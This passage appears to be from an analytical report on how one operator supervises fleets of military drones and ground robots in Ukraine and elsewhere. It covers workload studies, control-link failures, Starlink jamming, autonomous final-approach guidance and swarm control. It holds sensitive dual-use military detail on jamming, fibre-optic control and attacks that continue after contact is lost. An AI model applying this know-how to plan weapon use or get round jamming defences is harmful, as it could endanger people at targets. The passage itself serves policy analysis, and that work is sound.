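| Drones | Awareness of drones | Awareness of mission | Points inspected per drone | Total points inspected | Workload (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 | 198 | 4.2 |
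| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 | 382 | 5.8 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 | 482 | 6.3 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situational awareness. That range is generous for awareness of the drones themselves, because the score for knowing which drones were in trouble, and why, fell by more than a quarter between five and ten drones and hardly changed after that. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for real flights. One said ten would be pushing it and that they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

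Larger fleets still did more work. Ten drones inspected nearly twice as many points as five, and 15 inspected about 100 more than ten. The pilots may not have caused the lower output per drone in the largest fleet, because by the end those drones had inspected about 90 percent of all the points and had little left to do. A company that looked only at output would choose 15 drones, although its pilots would know much less about which ones were in trouble than with five.

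Pilots also worked differently as the fleet grew. One pilot rearranged routes with five drones so that the smaller buildings were finished first, but with 15 concentrated on keeping the drones safe and had no time to improve the plan. Another repeatedly went through a mental checklist of coverage, warnings and batteries. Several mostly left the drones alone until an alert sounded, which is manageable as long as the software detects every serious problem.

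Before the main study, Xu and colleagues used Olsen and Wood's formula to predict a suitable fleet size. In trials with three other pilots, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper limit, because real flights would have network delays, worse pictures and more at stake. By this estimate, ten drones would keep a pilot busy 94 percent of the time. To stay under 70 percent, a pilot could supervise at most seven, the middle of the range that Xu and colleagues recommend.

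An experiment with six people flying for seven minutes at a time can't establish a precise limit, and individual scores varied widely. But the result fits earlier simulations listed by Cummings and Mitchell, in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft or 1 and 8 ground vehicles, depending on how automated the vehicles were. A much better display and eighteen more years of automation have not clearly raised the number of drones that one person can follow individually.

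The fleets in this experiment also stayed the same size throughout each mission, while a unit with expendable robots loses some and gets replacements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to such changes. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate how hard the task had been.

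When a swarm shrank by two drones between clips, viewers tended to find the task as hard as before, or harder than it was for people who had watched the smaller number all along. An operator who loses two robots may therefore not feel relief straight away. Viewers made more mistakes when a swarm grew by eight or more, so a unit might do better to add replacements a few at a time. However, the effects of small changes were modest, and spotting a missing dot is very different from commanding robots.

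### Why 10 and 100 can both be right

The pilots in FleetScape dealt with drones one at a time, while the OFFSET commanders mostly dealt with groups. The fan-out formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an operator takes 60 seconds to order 20 robots to search a building, and the robots then work for 300 seconds. The order takes 3 seconds per robot, so fan-out is 303/3, or 101. If the same robots each need 30 seconds of individual help instead, fan-out is 11.

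One person can maintain a fan-out of 101 only while the robots can operate without individual attention. When the OFFSET commanders could no longer rely on automatic allocation, they had to select vehicles one at a time, and each order took far longer. Their system worked best when they could ignore a blocked robot and wait for it to free itself. That was acceptable in an exercise where one robot could usually replace another. But a commander can't ignore a blocked robot that is carrying a wounded soldier, even if all the others are working well.

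Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found the same trade-off in experiments. People needed group orders to run large numbers of robots, but group orders made it harder to see what individual robots were doing and to direct them. A claim that one person can run 100 robots therefore refers to how many will carry out that person's orders, while a claim of 10 refers to how many the person can follow and help individually. A buyer can learn little from either number without knowing the task, the number of helpers and how many lost robots the user will accept. Hunt and colleagues likewise consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task.

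Some of Ukraine's robot missions could suit group control better than others. Bombers on a planned route need their pilot mainly at the end, and a single order could direct many drones to search empty fields. Supply robots mostly get stuck one at a time, in separate craters or tangles of cable, so a group order would do little to free them. Better navigation software could help by lengthening each robot's neglect time, which is how long it can operate without a person's attention.

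The *GURU* paper on coordinating teams of aircraft concludes from OFFSET that operators of large teams should move from continuous piloting to setting goals and limits, handling exceptions and authorising actions. An operator can set one goal for 100 robots as quickly as for ten, but authorising attacks takes longer with more robots if a person has to look at each target. At 30 seconds per target, ten robots that each found a target at the same time would keep the operator busy for five minutes, and 100 would do so for 50 minutes, by which time many of the targets would have moved. The operator could spend less time on each target, which makes it more tempting to accept whatever the software suggests, or could approve the whole group without looking at every target.

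## What a robot does when the control link fails

A person can supervise a robot only while the control link works. When the link fails, the robot does whatever its crew set it up to do. It may stop, come back, continue along its route or, if it is a weapon, finish its attack.

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk had to bring back a wounded soldier along a route they considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. They sent a Bizon ground robot, which was out for 12 hours, Bidochko reports. An FPV drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact with its operator, but the soldier survived. At its average speed of 2 km/h, the robot loses about 33 metres of progress for each minute without contact. A permanent loss of contact could have been far worse, because someone might have had to walk the same mined route to reach the soldier.

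### The links in use

Ukrainian units switch between direct radio, relays, the Starlink satellite service and fibre-optic cable, depending on distance, terrain and jamming. Civilian robots in cities mostly use mobile networks.

| Link | Range | Delay | Video | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | A few km for a ground robot, more for a high-flying drone | Very short | Good nearby, worse with distance | Lowest | Jamming, hills, buildings, other transmitters |
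| Relay or mesh network | Tens of km | Short, but grows with each relay | Machines share the capacity | Extra machines, often with their own operators | The loss of a relay can break the chain |
| Satellite (Starlink) | Almost anywhere the provider allows | Usually under a tenth of a second | Often poor | A terminal for each robot and a subscription | Jamming, a blocked view of the sky, loss of access |
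| Mobile network | Wherever there is coverage | Usually under a tenth of a second, longer when busy | Good in most cities | Low, because the masts already exist | Tunnels, overload, power cuts, damaged masts |
| Fibre-optic cable | From about 6 km to 50 km or more | Almost none | Excellent | A reel for each trip, and its weight | Blast, shrapnel or rough ground cuts the cable |

Direct radio works badly for ground robots because their antennas are low. On flat ground, the line of sight between two antennas one metre high ends at about 7 km, and any hill shortens it. Manufacturers designed many early Ukrainian ground robots for control from 2 to 5 km away, according to Bidochko, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km. A relay drone 100 metres up could have a line of sight to the robot from about 39 km away. In a mesh network, every machine passes on the others' messages, so messages can go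 round a destroyed machine if another is within range.

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the robot's receiver, and it is usually closer to the robot than the operator is. When a drone is 10 km from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of the same power, the jamming it receives is about 400 times as strong as the operator's signal. The link is therefore most likely to fail just before the drone reaches a defended target. It can fail there even without a jammer, because a drone that dives towards the ground may drop out of its operator's line of sight. An army's own transmitters also interfere with its control links. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine bomb-disposal technician, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that both this "electronic fratricide" and Russian jamming degrade Ukrainian radio control.

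Starlink has a shorter delay than traditional communications satellites because its satellites orbit much lower. A traditional satellite, 36,000 km up, adds about half a second between a command and the picture of its result, and a drone at 100 km/h flies 14 metres in that time. Video is harder for Starlink because a robot has to upload its pictures, and consumer satellite services have less capacity for uploads than for downloads. Rivero writes that terminals often provide as little as 10 megabits per second, which makes for a poor picture. Bidochko says the upload capacity is frequently too small for a combat robot's continuous video, even without jamming. A driver can therefore be unable to see a crater ahead even when the link is working.

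Fibre-optic cable gives a clear picture and has no radio signal to jam. The drone unwinds the cable from a reel as it flies, and the weight of the reel leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* that the F5, a small FPV drone that carries one kilogram, flies 6 km on fibre. Larger drones go much further. A Russian soldier who winds the reels told the defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, in September 2026 that 10 km was a serious achievement when he started and that the figure was now 50 km. Safronov (2026) reports in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* that a Chinese company sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia, but this does not prove that drones regularly fly that far.

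### Jamming Starlink

In June 2026, reports began to circulate of a Russian system called Volna Kupol Garant that jams Starlink satellites. In The Insider's *Russia launches mass production of electronic warfare systems to counter Starlink* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, explained that the system's dishes follow a passing satellite and transmit interference at it, so that it can't receive signals from ordinary terminals on the ground. He said eight dishes were enough to disrupt service across about 20 square kilometres. In October, 24 Канал's *Россия создает "купол" против Starlink* (2026) ("Russia is creating a 'dome' against Starlink") described a version with eight dishes on six trailers that could work in several frequency bands.

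Ukrainian crews confirm that jamming is a problem. Four drone commanders and pilots told Reuters that Russia had installed jammers near towns and military sites, including some that can disrupt Starlink (South China Morning Post, 2026, *Russia deploys powerful jammers to disrupt Starlink*). The jammers protect the targets of Ukraine's "mid-strike" drones, which are often controlled through Starlink and hit fuel stores, supply lines and command centres dozens of kilometres behind the front.

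A Russian defence industry source told the state news agency TASS that several Volna Kupol Garant electronic warfare systems could shut down Starlink across a region and that dozens could temporarily disrupt the whole service (*Russia begins mass production of Volna Kupol Garant EW system*). The analysts whom The Insider interviewed were sceptical. Each system costs about $1.5 million, can't move, and gives away its position whenever it transmits. Covering a strip 1,000 km long and 20 km deep would take 1,000 systems, at a cost of $1.5 billion, and Ukraine has already destroyed some. One analyst expects Russia to put them around important sites, since it can't cover large areas continuously.

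Thomas Withington of RUSI points out that a circle of 20 square kilometres has a radius of only 2.5 km, so a drone can fly around it. The area is a bigger obstacle for a ground robot. A drone at 100 km/h would cross the circle's 5 km diameter in three minutes, but the Bizon would have needed two and a half hours at the speed it averaged near Pokrovsk. So far the jamming is aimed mainly at drones far behind the front, where few ground robots go.

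An army can also lose a satellite link without jamming, as Russian units did with Starlink in February 2026. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet. Bidochko thinks the network could eventually let Russia control drones anywhere over Ukraine.

### Stop, return or keep going

A robot that stops when it loses contact needs the least preparation. The crew only has to set how long it waits before stopping, and then nobody can move it remotely until the link returns. Stopping usually suits a delivery robot on a pavement, but in war it endangers anyone the robot is carrying and anyone who has to retrieve it or finish its job.

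In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero once spent nearly 40 minutes inching a Talon bomb-disposal robot down a ravine towards a suspected mine while his team waited in the open. His robot regularly lost contact behind buildings and in ditches, which was the most common reason his team's missions failed. When that happened, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand.

If the robot is to return, the crew has to choose a destination, a route, and how long it should try to regain contact first. The robot then has to find its way back, possibly with GPS jammed as well, and a new mine or crater can stop it. Returning also puts the crew at some risk, because an enemy drone can follow the robot and a strike robot comes back with its explosives on board. For the evacuation near Pokrovsk, the right choice would have depended on when the link failed. If it failed on the way out, turning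 back would have left the soldier waiting for another robot. If it failed after the soldier was on board, returning would have meant continuing the planned trip.

A robot that continues its route after losing contact follows a plan based on older information. The US Army has tried this with ULTRA, an off-road vehicle that can carry up to 1,000 pounds (450 kg). According to Joint Base San Antonio, soldiers have complete oversight of the vehicle while it is connected and can program it beforehand to drive in a pattern or to a precise location. At its top speed of 35 miles per hour, it would travel almost a kilometre in a minute without contact. The people most at risk are those on the route, such as a wounded soldier lying on the track or civilians on a road. A supply robot might also deliver ammunition to a position that the enemy has captured since the robot left.

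Robots can also plan to be out of contact for a limited time. *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for teams of robots that explore places such as caves, where radio range is short. When two robots meet, they combine their maps and agree when and where to meet next. At least one robot must return with news within a maximum interval set by the operator. If a robot has found something that needs a person, other robots form a relay chain so that the operator can see live video and take over. In one demonstration, two robots relayed the signals while the operator used a third to open a door.

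This keeps difficult decisions with the operator, but it takes time and ties up robots. A robot that needs help has to wait until word reaches the operator and the chain is in place, and the robots in the chain can't explore in the meantime. That may be acceptable in a cave, but near the front a row of parked relay robots would be an easy target.

### Finishing an attack

A weapon that continues an attack without its control link mainly endangers whoever is at the target. Final-approach guidance lets the weapon continue. The operator marks an object in the camera picture, and the software then finds the same object in each new image and steers towards it.

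The Kolibri 10 Advance, a Ukrainian FPV drone, has a module named TFL-1 that lets it finish an attack by itself after the control link fails. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) ("Ukrainian FPV drone with AI has learned to attack even after losing contact") reports that the operator can lock on to a target up to one kilometre away and, while the link lasts, change the aiming point or correct the attack. The makers say the drone can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 km/h. It also has a cruise mode that holds its course, height and speed without constant commands, which helps it through heavy interference earlier in the flight.

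If the drone flies at 100 km/h and loses its link a kilometre from a stationary truck, the operator sees the truck for the last time 36 seconds before impact. In that time soldiers could start to surrender or a bus could pull up alongside, and nobody could call off the attack. Artillery crews accept a similar gap, since a shell can take as long to land and nobody can recall it either. Unlike many gunners, though, the drone operator has seen the target less than a minute before the hit.

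Software that follows a target has to work out where the truck the operator marked is now, while software that chooses a target has to decide which of the objects it detects is a legitimate one. When the software chooses, the people in charge approve a description, such as "military trucks in this area", and may never see the particular truck it selects. A drone that makes a mistake while following usually hits something near the target or something that looks like it. A mistake in choosing can happen anywhere the drone searches, and every drone with the same software may repeat it.

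In practice the boundary isn't always clear. If the marked truck drives behind a barn and two trucks come out, the software has to pick one or abort the attack. A cautious design would abort, though more attacks would fail as a result.

The makers of TFL-1 estimate that it makes combat missions two to four times as successful, but 24 Канал notes that they give no details of how they tested it. If they mean the share of attacks that succeed, the claim implies that ordinary drones did badly, since their success rate must have been at most 50 percent to double and at most 25 percent to quadruple. The improvement could therefore be real where jamming is heavy and much smaller elsewhere. A success rate also doesn't distinguish the most important kind of error, hitting the wrong vehicle, from missing.

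### Does jamming force autonomy?

Many people who build and buy these systems argue that jamming forces armies to let software finish the task. They say that the enemy will cut the control links, that cheap robots can't carry links that resist jamming, and that software can do what is left of the task.

Control links fail, but not everywhere or all the time. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in November 2026, mostly under remote control, which therefore works often enough to supply a large army. The break in the link near Pokrovsk was brief. Link failure is a much greater concern in the last kilometre before a defended target, where the drone is close to the jammers and far from its operator.

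Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia also stepped up its use of fibre-optic Molniya attack drones in November 2026. These fly at 50 metres and are hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). 24 Канал writes that manufacturers who once relied on fibre to beat jamming increasingly fit AI modules instead, but the National Guard's figures suggest that both are spreading for now.

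Fibre has limits that better reels won't remove. A robot that drives out and back can tangle itself in its own cable, so fibre suits one-way drones better than supply robots. Fibre could also run short. If half of the 7 million drones that Ukraine planned to build in 2026 each used 20 km of fibre, they would need 70 million km in a year. China has more than 60 percent of the world's capacity to make optical fibre, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in July 2026, so an army that depends on fibre may depend on China too.

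Better radio links also help. The Kolibri 10 Advance communicates on two frequency bands, which makes it harder to jam even before its software takes over. Bidochko cites the Kyiv School of Economics Institute, which lists automatic switching between communication channels among the most urgent improvements for ground robots. If a robot could switch from Starlink to radio by itself, its operator would stay in control through many of the link failures that now leave it stranded.

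Whether software can do the rest depends on the task. RAND's point that onboard computing is expensive probably still holds for driving across a battlefield, but following a marked target is much easier. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes the Vyriy 15, an FPV drone in the $500 class that has final-approach guidance and reportedly hit Russian supplies 110 km away. So the cost of computing no longer keeps this function off cheap drones. If a $500 drone succeeds in one attack out of five, each success costs $2,500. Software that doubled the success rate would pay for itself even if it added nearly $500 to the price.

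When the control link fails, the operator can no longer steer the robot or change the decision to attack. Final-approach guidance takes over the steering, but it does not judge whether the target is still a lawful and sensible one. People who say that jamming makes autonomy necessary often write as though software had replaced that judgment too.

The argument also leaves out the option of abandoning the mission. This should be cheap for an expendable robot. If a $500 drone loses its link and crashes in an empty field, the crew misses a chance but can send another. But if robots gave up every time, a defender could protect any site with a good enough jammer, so armies will want some way to finish attacks on important targets. Giving up does the most harm when a robot is carrying a wounded soldier, but then the software only needs to drive. Jamming therefore gives armies a strong reason to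 automate driving and a good reason to automate the approach to a target that a person has selected, but much less reason to let software choose targets.

### How autonomous the robots in use are

According to Bidochko, most systems described as autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles while operators make the important decisions. Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of systems used in combat are truly autonomous, but this is hard to check because it depends on what counts as "truly" autonomous. A drone that finishes an attack on a marked target may not qualify, although no person can control it for the last few seconds. Even 1 percent would be 70,000 of the drones Ukraine planned to build in 2026, or about 320 of November's ground-robot missions.

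Accounts of recent fighting mostly fit a low figure. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya in which three drones and two ground robots, each with a large-calibre machine gun, killed a squad of five Russian soldiers. No Ukrainian infantry took part, but operators controlled all five machines.

Tencore, the maker of the TERMIT, said in December 2026 that AI had driven ground robots along a 17-hour front-line route, and that this was the first operation of its kind in the world (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). Tencore's video connects the mission with Ukraine's Achilles brigade. In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only that its first combat mission with the system, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first, and it did not name the unit.

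If Tencore's account is right, software can now do more of the driving than the Ark Robotics estimate might suggest. But a first mission is little evidence of how many robots drive themselves, and its duration doesn't show how often a person had to take over. If the robot needed help every five minutes, the software would have freed little of its operator's time. Remote control would have occupied at least one operator per robot for all 17 hours, even with a perfect link, so an army short of people would want this software regardless of jamming.

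## Software that lets one operator direct a group

One operator can supervise several robots at once if they drive or fly themselves, but each robot still needs a route, and the operator has to know where they all are. Group-control software plans the routes and shows all the robots in one interface. In November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that a battalion at the front was using such a system to deliver supplies by drone.

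### Marking an area on a map

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how one operator directs a group of drones. The operator marks an area on a digital map, and software calculates routes for the whole group that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area by themselves, without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes of the mission.

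This could save pilots a lot of time. Suppose a drone takes 20 minutes to reach an infantry position and place its load, with the placement taking the last four minutes. A pilot who flies the whole round trip by hand spends 40 minutes on each delivery. If the software flies everything but the placement, the pilot spends four minutes on each delivery and could make ten in the same time, if the unit had enough drones, batteries and people to load them.

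The ministry says that flying without GPS makes the drones "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. This claim is too strong, because the ministry also credits "secure communications" with keeping the drones on course, and a jammer might attack those communications instead. The ministry doesn't explain how the drones navigate, but one common technique measures how long radio signals take to travel between a drone and ground stations at known positions. A signal travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so the delays give the drone's distance from each station, and the distances from several stations give its position. A drone that relies on this technique can't determine its position without the signals.

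The ministry says the battalion, the 108th "Da Vinci Wolves", doubled its number of cargo deliveries within a month. The Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua (2026) reported the same result as twice the amount of cargo, which is a different claim, since a unit could double its deliveries by sending smaller loads. The ministry doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made before the increase, how many drones and operators took part, or how many drones it lost.

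Other changes could explain some of the increase. The battalion may have received more drones that month, or had better weather. Deliveries by robot were also growing across the army, where ground-robot missions rose by just under 20 percent a month on average between January and August 2026. A doubling in one month is much faster than that, but the ministry had an obvious reason to publicise a unit that did well. Comparing the battalion's deliveries per operator-hour with those of a similar unit without the software would provide much better evidence.

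If the software cuts a pilot's work by nine-tenths, as in the example, a mere doubling of deliveries would suggest that something other than pilots' time was limiting them, perhaps a shortage of batteries or of people to prepare the drones. According to Euromaidan Press, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade has warned that one kind of automation, launching interceptor drones from ground robots, needs more people, not fewer.

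### Three ways to direct six drones

Suppose an operator has six armed drones and wants to find and attack military trucks in a wood. The simplest software sends the drones there in sequence, and the operator handles them one at a time. In a second design, the operator gives the whole group a task, such as "search this wood", and software divides the wood into strips and assigns them to the drones. In a swarm, the drones divide the work among themselves and divide it again when one finds a truck or gets shot down.

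| Design | What the operator sees | What the operator can veto | What the operator can't follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Every drone's position, and the picture from one camera | Each attack, because no drone attacks until the operator takes control | What the other five cameras show in the meantime |
| Tasks for a group | The plan, the group's progress and any alerts | The task, and each attack if the software has to ask | How each drone does its part and why the software chose it |
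| Swarm | The mission area and whatever the drones report | The mission, and each target if the drones wait for approval | Which drone has which job at a given moment, and why jobs changed hands |

A veto is harder to use in a swarm than it appears in the table. Suppose the operator realises that one of the trucks is an ambulance and recalls the drone heading for it. If the software treats the recalled drone as lost, it may assign the attack to another. The operator therefore has to cancel the target, and the cancellation has to reach every drone that could take over the attack, including any that are out of contact. An operator who handles drones one at a time doesn't have this problem, because the other five drones won't attack the ambulance without an order.

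Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a hundred drones on pre-programmed routes are only a large salvo, though journalists often call any large drone attack a swarm. Most Russian Shahed attacks are salvos in this sense. So is an attack in which drones follow a synchronised plan without communicating, although people on the ground might not be able to tell it from a swarm. In June 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine used 117 FPV drones to attack Russian air bases thousands of kilometres from the front. These drones did not act as a swarm either, because people had coordinated them beforehand.

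### What units use in combat

Much of the group control in combat consists of one operator directing several machines one at a time. The ministry's system works this way, as does the software that lets one pilot in Lasar's Group line up strikes with up to five bombers. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian company, sells modules that let a Mavic camera drone fly to an observation point, work for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. Its chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, says reconnaissance accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the current need for autonomy.

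Sine Engineering also makes Pasika, software that lets one operator launch several drones towards areas marked on a map and then switch between their cameras to pick targets. In an article reposted by MEXC, the company claims that Pasika increases operational efficiency three to five times, but "efficiency" could mean strikes per pilot, strikes per drone or something else.

Russia appears to be working on the same design. In August 2025, a source in its defence industry told the state news agency TASS that Russian forces had combat-tested software that lets one operator run several FPV drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. The drones hold their course in a cruise mode while the operator switches between them. The source said the software could shorten training by one to two months. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a separate Russian claim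 that one operator can control up to ten attack drones with the help of Supercam reconnaissance drones.

True swarms have also been used in combat, though only small ones. With Swarmer's Styx software, the operator defines the mission and a target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, react to losses and coordinate parts of an attack without a separate command for each decision. Militarnyi describes the software's combat use as tactical, with groups of three, eight or even 25 drones. It concludes that neither Ukraine nor Russia yet uses swarms at scale.

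Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or about 3,400 a month. They develop such systems themselves, and it is unclear from the word "supported" how many of those missions involved several drones sharing out tasks. They also say an operator confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. Their description is compatible with Militarnyi's if a person approves the target and the drones decide which of them attacks it and when. Whether that amounts to human control depends on what the person knows about the target when approving it.

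Chulyk estimates that an AI drone that finds and destroys a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone with software-assisted aiming. Leaving aside pilots' time, a swarm drone would have to replace three to four of the piloted ones to justify its price. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. If that is right, the extra cost is justified on those missions but perhaps not on easy ones.

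### Delta connects people

Delta is Ukraine's battle-management platform, not one of these three designs, although accounts of drone warfare often mention them together. It lets soldiers follow the battle in real time, even on a phone, according to Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони* (2026) ("The enemy in the palm of your hand"). РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) ("Ninefold growth") reports that soldiers have recorded more than 3 million strike missions in one of its modules, Mission Control. The points system that rewards drone units also uses the module's records, according to Livingstone's *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* (2026).

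*Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes another Ukrainian app, which lets one operator assign targets to drone crews in real time from a tablet. The operator directs many drones in a sense, but each drone still has a crew. If the operator marks the wrong house, the crew may notice civilians outside it and ask before attacking. Software like this saves time on radio calls and helps units avoid attacking the same target twice, but it doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed.

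Other armies want these systems too. Militarnyi's *Germany First to Gain Access to Ukraine’s DELTA System* (2026) reports that Germany will be the first foreign country to get access to Delta. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the Chinese army's newspaper have cited Delta and argued that drone war moves too fast for China's chain of command. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers decide for themselves. If junior officers must request permission for every strike, faster software will mostly lengthen the queue of requests.

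### Plain-language orders

The Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to let one person give tasks to a mixed group of drones, ground robots and sea drones. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for machines (DIU (2026)). Companies go through a series of increasingly difficult tests and drop out if they fail one.

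Breaking Defense (2026) describes the Orchestrator as an AI mediator that would, in theory, let an ordinary service member direct a whole group without special training. The Pentagon wants it because American commanders, unlike Ukrainian units, can't spare a soldier to operate each drone (Defense One, 2026). In late November 2026 it was still in development. The Pentagon said it had "advanced" the program and would publish results when the challenge ends (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026), so no published figures yet support officials' statements that it cuts operators' workload.

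Orders in ordinary language would be quicker to give but easier to misunderstand. "Stop anything leaving the village" could mean watch, block or attack. A human subordinate would probably know which from the situation, or ask. Software can reduce the risk by showing its interpretation on a map before any robot moves, though a commander in a hurry may approve it without looking closely. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon group running the challenge with DIU, said the human must always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". That standard is hard to meet if the software revises its plan for dozens of robots every few seconds.

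### Trials in America, Taiwan and China

Hivemind, made by the American company Shield AI, is software that runs on the aircraft or boats it controls. In a 2026 test in Oklahoma, it coordinated the V-BAT, a drone that can circle for hours, with the Hornet, a fast attack drone. The V-BAT relayed messages between the ground station and the Hornets, including when jamming threatened the direct signal. People had loaded only a general mission plan before launch. In flight, Hivemind changed routes and redistributed targets among the drones without human intervention, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

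This is a swarm by the definition above, but the account comes from the company and describes a test in which nobody was trying to shoot the drones down. Shield AI has run other trials with larger machines. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats* reports that several sea drones identified and escorted a vessel in Taiwan. The company has since announced a demonstration with sea drones from the British manufacturer Kraken (Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026)). In November 2026, uncrewed jets far larger than any small drone flew in formation and practised air combat (Stassis (2026), *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). These trials suggest that the same software can run on many kinds of vehicle, but they are weaker evidence of how it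 would perform against an enemy who jams, deceives and destroys its vehicles.

China has also shown its systems mainly in demonstrations. In March 2026, state television broadcast the first complete demonstration of Atlas, which combines a drone launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports an unusually frank assessment by the state-owned electronics company CETC. CETC considers swarms of identical drones mature and says they can reorganise by themselves after losses or jamming. The problems it lists as unsolved include operating mixed groups of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, spotting small targets against a cluttered background, and adapting tactics to an opponent. It complains that parts of the industry care more about hype than results.

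CETC sells this technology, so the weaknesses it admits are more credible than the strengths it claims. Those weaknesses are also a problem for the Pentagon, because the Orchestrator has to direct a mixed fleet. The Oklahoma test made some progress by joining two types of drone. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls China's study of the war the most systematic of any outside power, but notes the limits of learning from a war China is not fighting.

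### One wrong order, ten drones

When one person directs a group, a single mistake can affect every machine in it. Suppose ten crews each control one drone, and each crew has an independent 5 percent chance of attacking the wrong place. On average, 0.5 drones per mission will attack the wrong place. If one operator with the same error rate gives a single order to all ten drones, the average stays the same, but the chance that all ten attack the wrong place rises from about 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 20.

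In practice, the crews' mistakes are seldom so independent. If all ten receive the same wrong coordinates, they may all set off for the wrong place, but each crew can still recognise the mistake when it sees the target. A group under one operator has fewer people who could notice it. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can't compensate for unreliable information and can "accelerate the consequences". They add that there may be little chance to correct a mistake once the drones are in contested airspace and start losing contact.

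They propose that NATO define how accurate, recent and well checked information must be before an autonomous system can act on it. Ukrainian units already have such working thresholds, but many apply only to one unit or type of mission. A common standard should lead to fewer bad orders. It would help less when the information was correct at launch but the situation then changed, for example because a bus parked beside the target.

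Launching drones in sequence also gives some protection against sending them all to the wrong place. If they leave two minutes apart on a 20-minute flight, ten others are already in the air when the operator sees from the first drone's picture that the destination is wrong. The operator can turn them back as long as the link works. If all 11 arrived together, the operator would see the mistake only after every drone had made the trip. But attackers often prefer drones to arrive together, because it is then harder for defenders to stop them all.

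Hard limits, such as a boundary that no drone may cross, can prevent a group from following a mistaken order to go to the wrong town, but not an order to attack the wrong building inside the boundary. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, Richard Drake proposes that operators set objectives and constraints for the group but still authorise each engagement. Authorising each one separately gives the operator another chance to notice a mistake, if there is time to look.

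### Groups that behave in unexpected ways

Drones in a group can each follow a sensible rule and still produce a bad result together. Suppose jamming splits a swarm into two halves that can't communicate with each other. Each half may conclude that the other has been shot down and take over its targets. Some targets then get attacked twice, and drones from both halves may arrive in the same airspace without knowing the others are there. The designer can make each half wait before taking over, but then the swarm will be slow to replace drones that really are lost.

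Such cases multiply quickly as a group grows. Three drones form three pairs that can get in each other's way, eight form 28, and 25 form 300. If each of 25 drones is either working or lost, the group has more than 33 million possible states, too many to test in flight. One developer, quoted by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, says a single swarm can now include up to 690 drones, which would form 237,705 pairs. Splitting the swarm into groups by task, as the developer describes, reduces the interactions but doesn't remove them.

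The same developer argues that a true swarm has no leader and therefore no single point of failure, so it can survive the loss of any one drone. A relay like the V-BAT is easier to understand because all messages pass through it, but an enemy who destroys it may cut the operator off from the whole group. A second relay would help but would require another aircraft. Designers can test many more combinations in simulation than in flight, but they can find only the problems that the simulation can represent. The robots in the OFFSET exercise had software to clear traffic jams but still blocked each other near the launch area.

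### Losing sight of the rest

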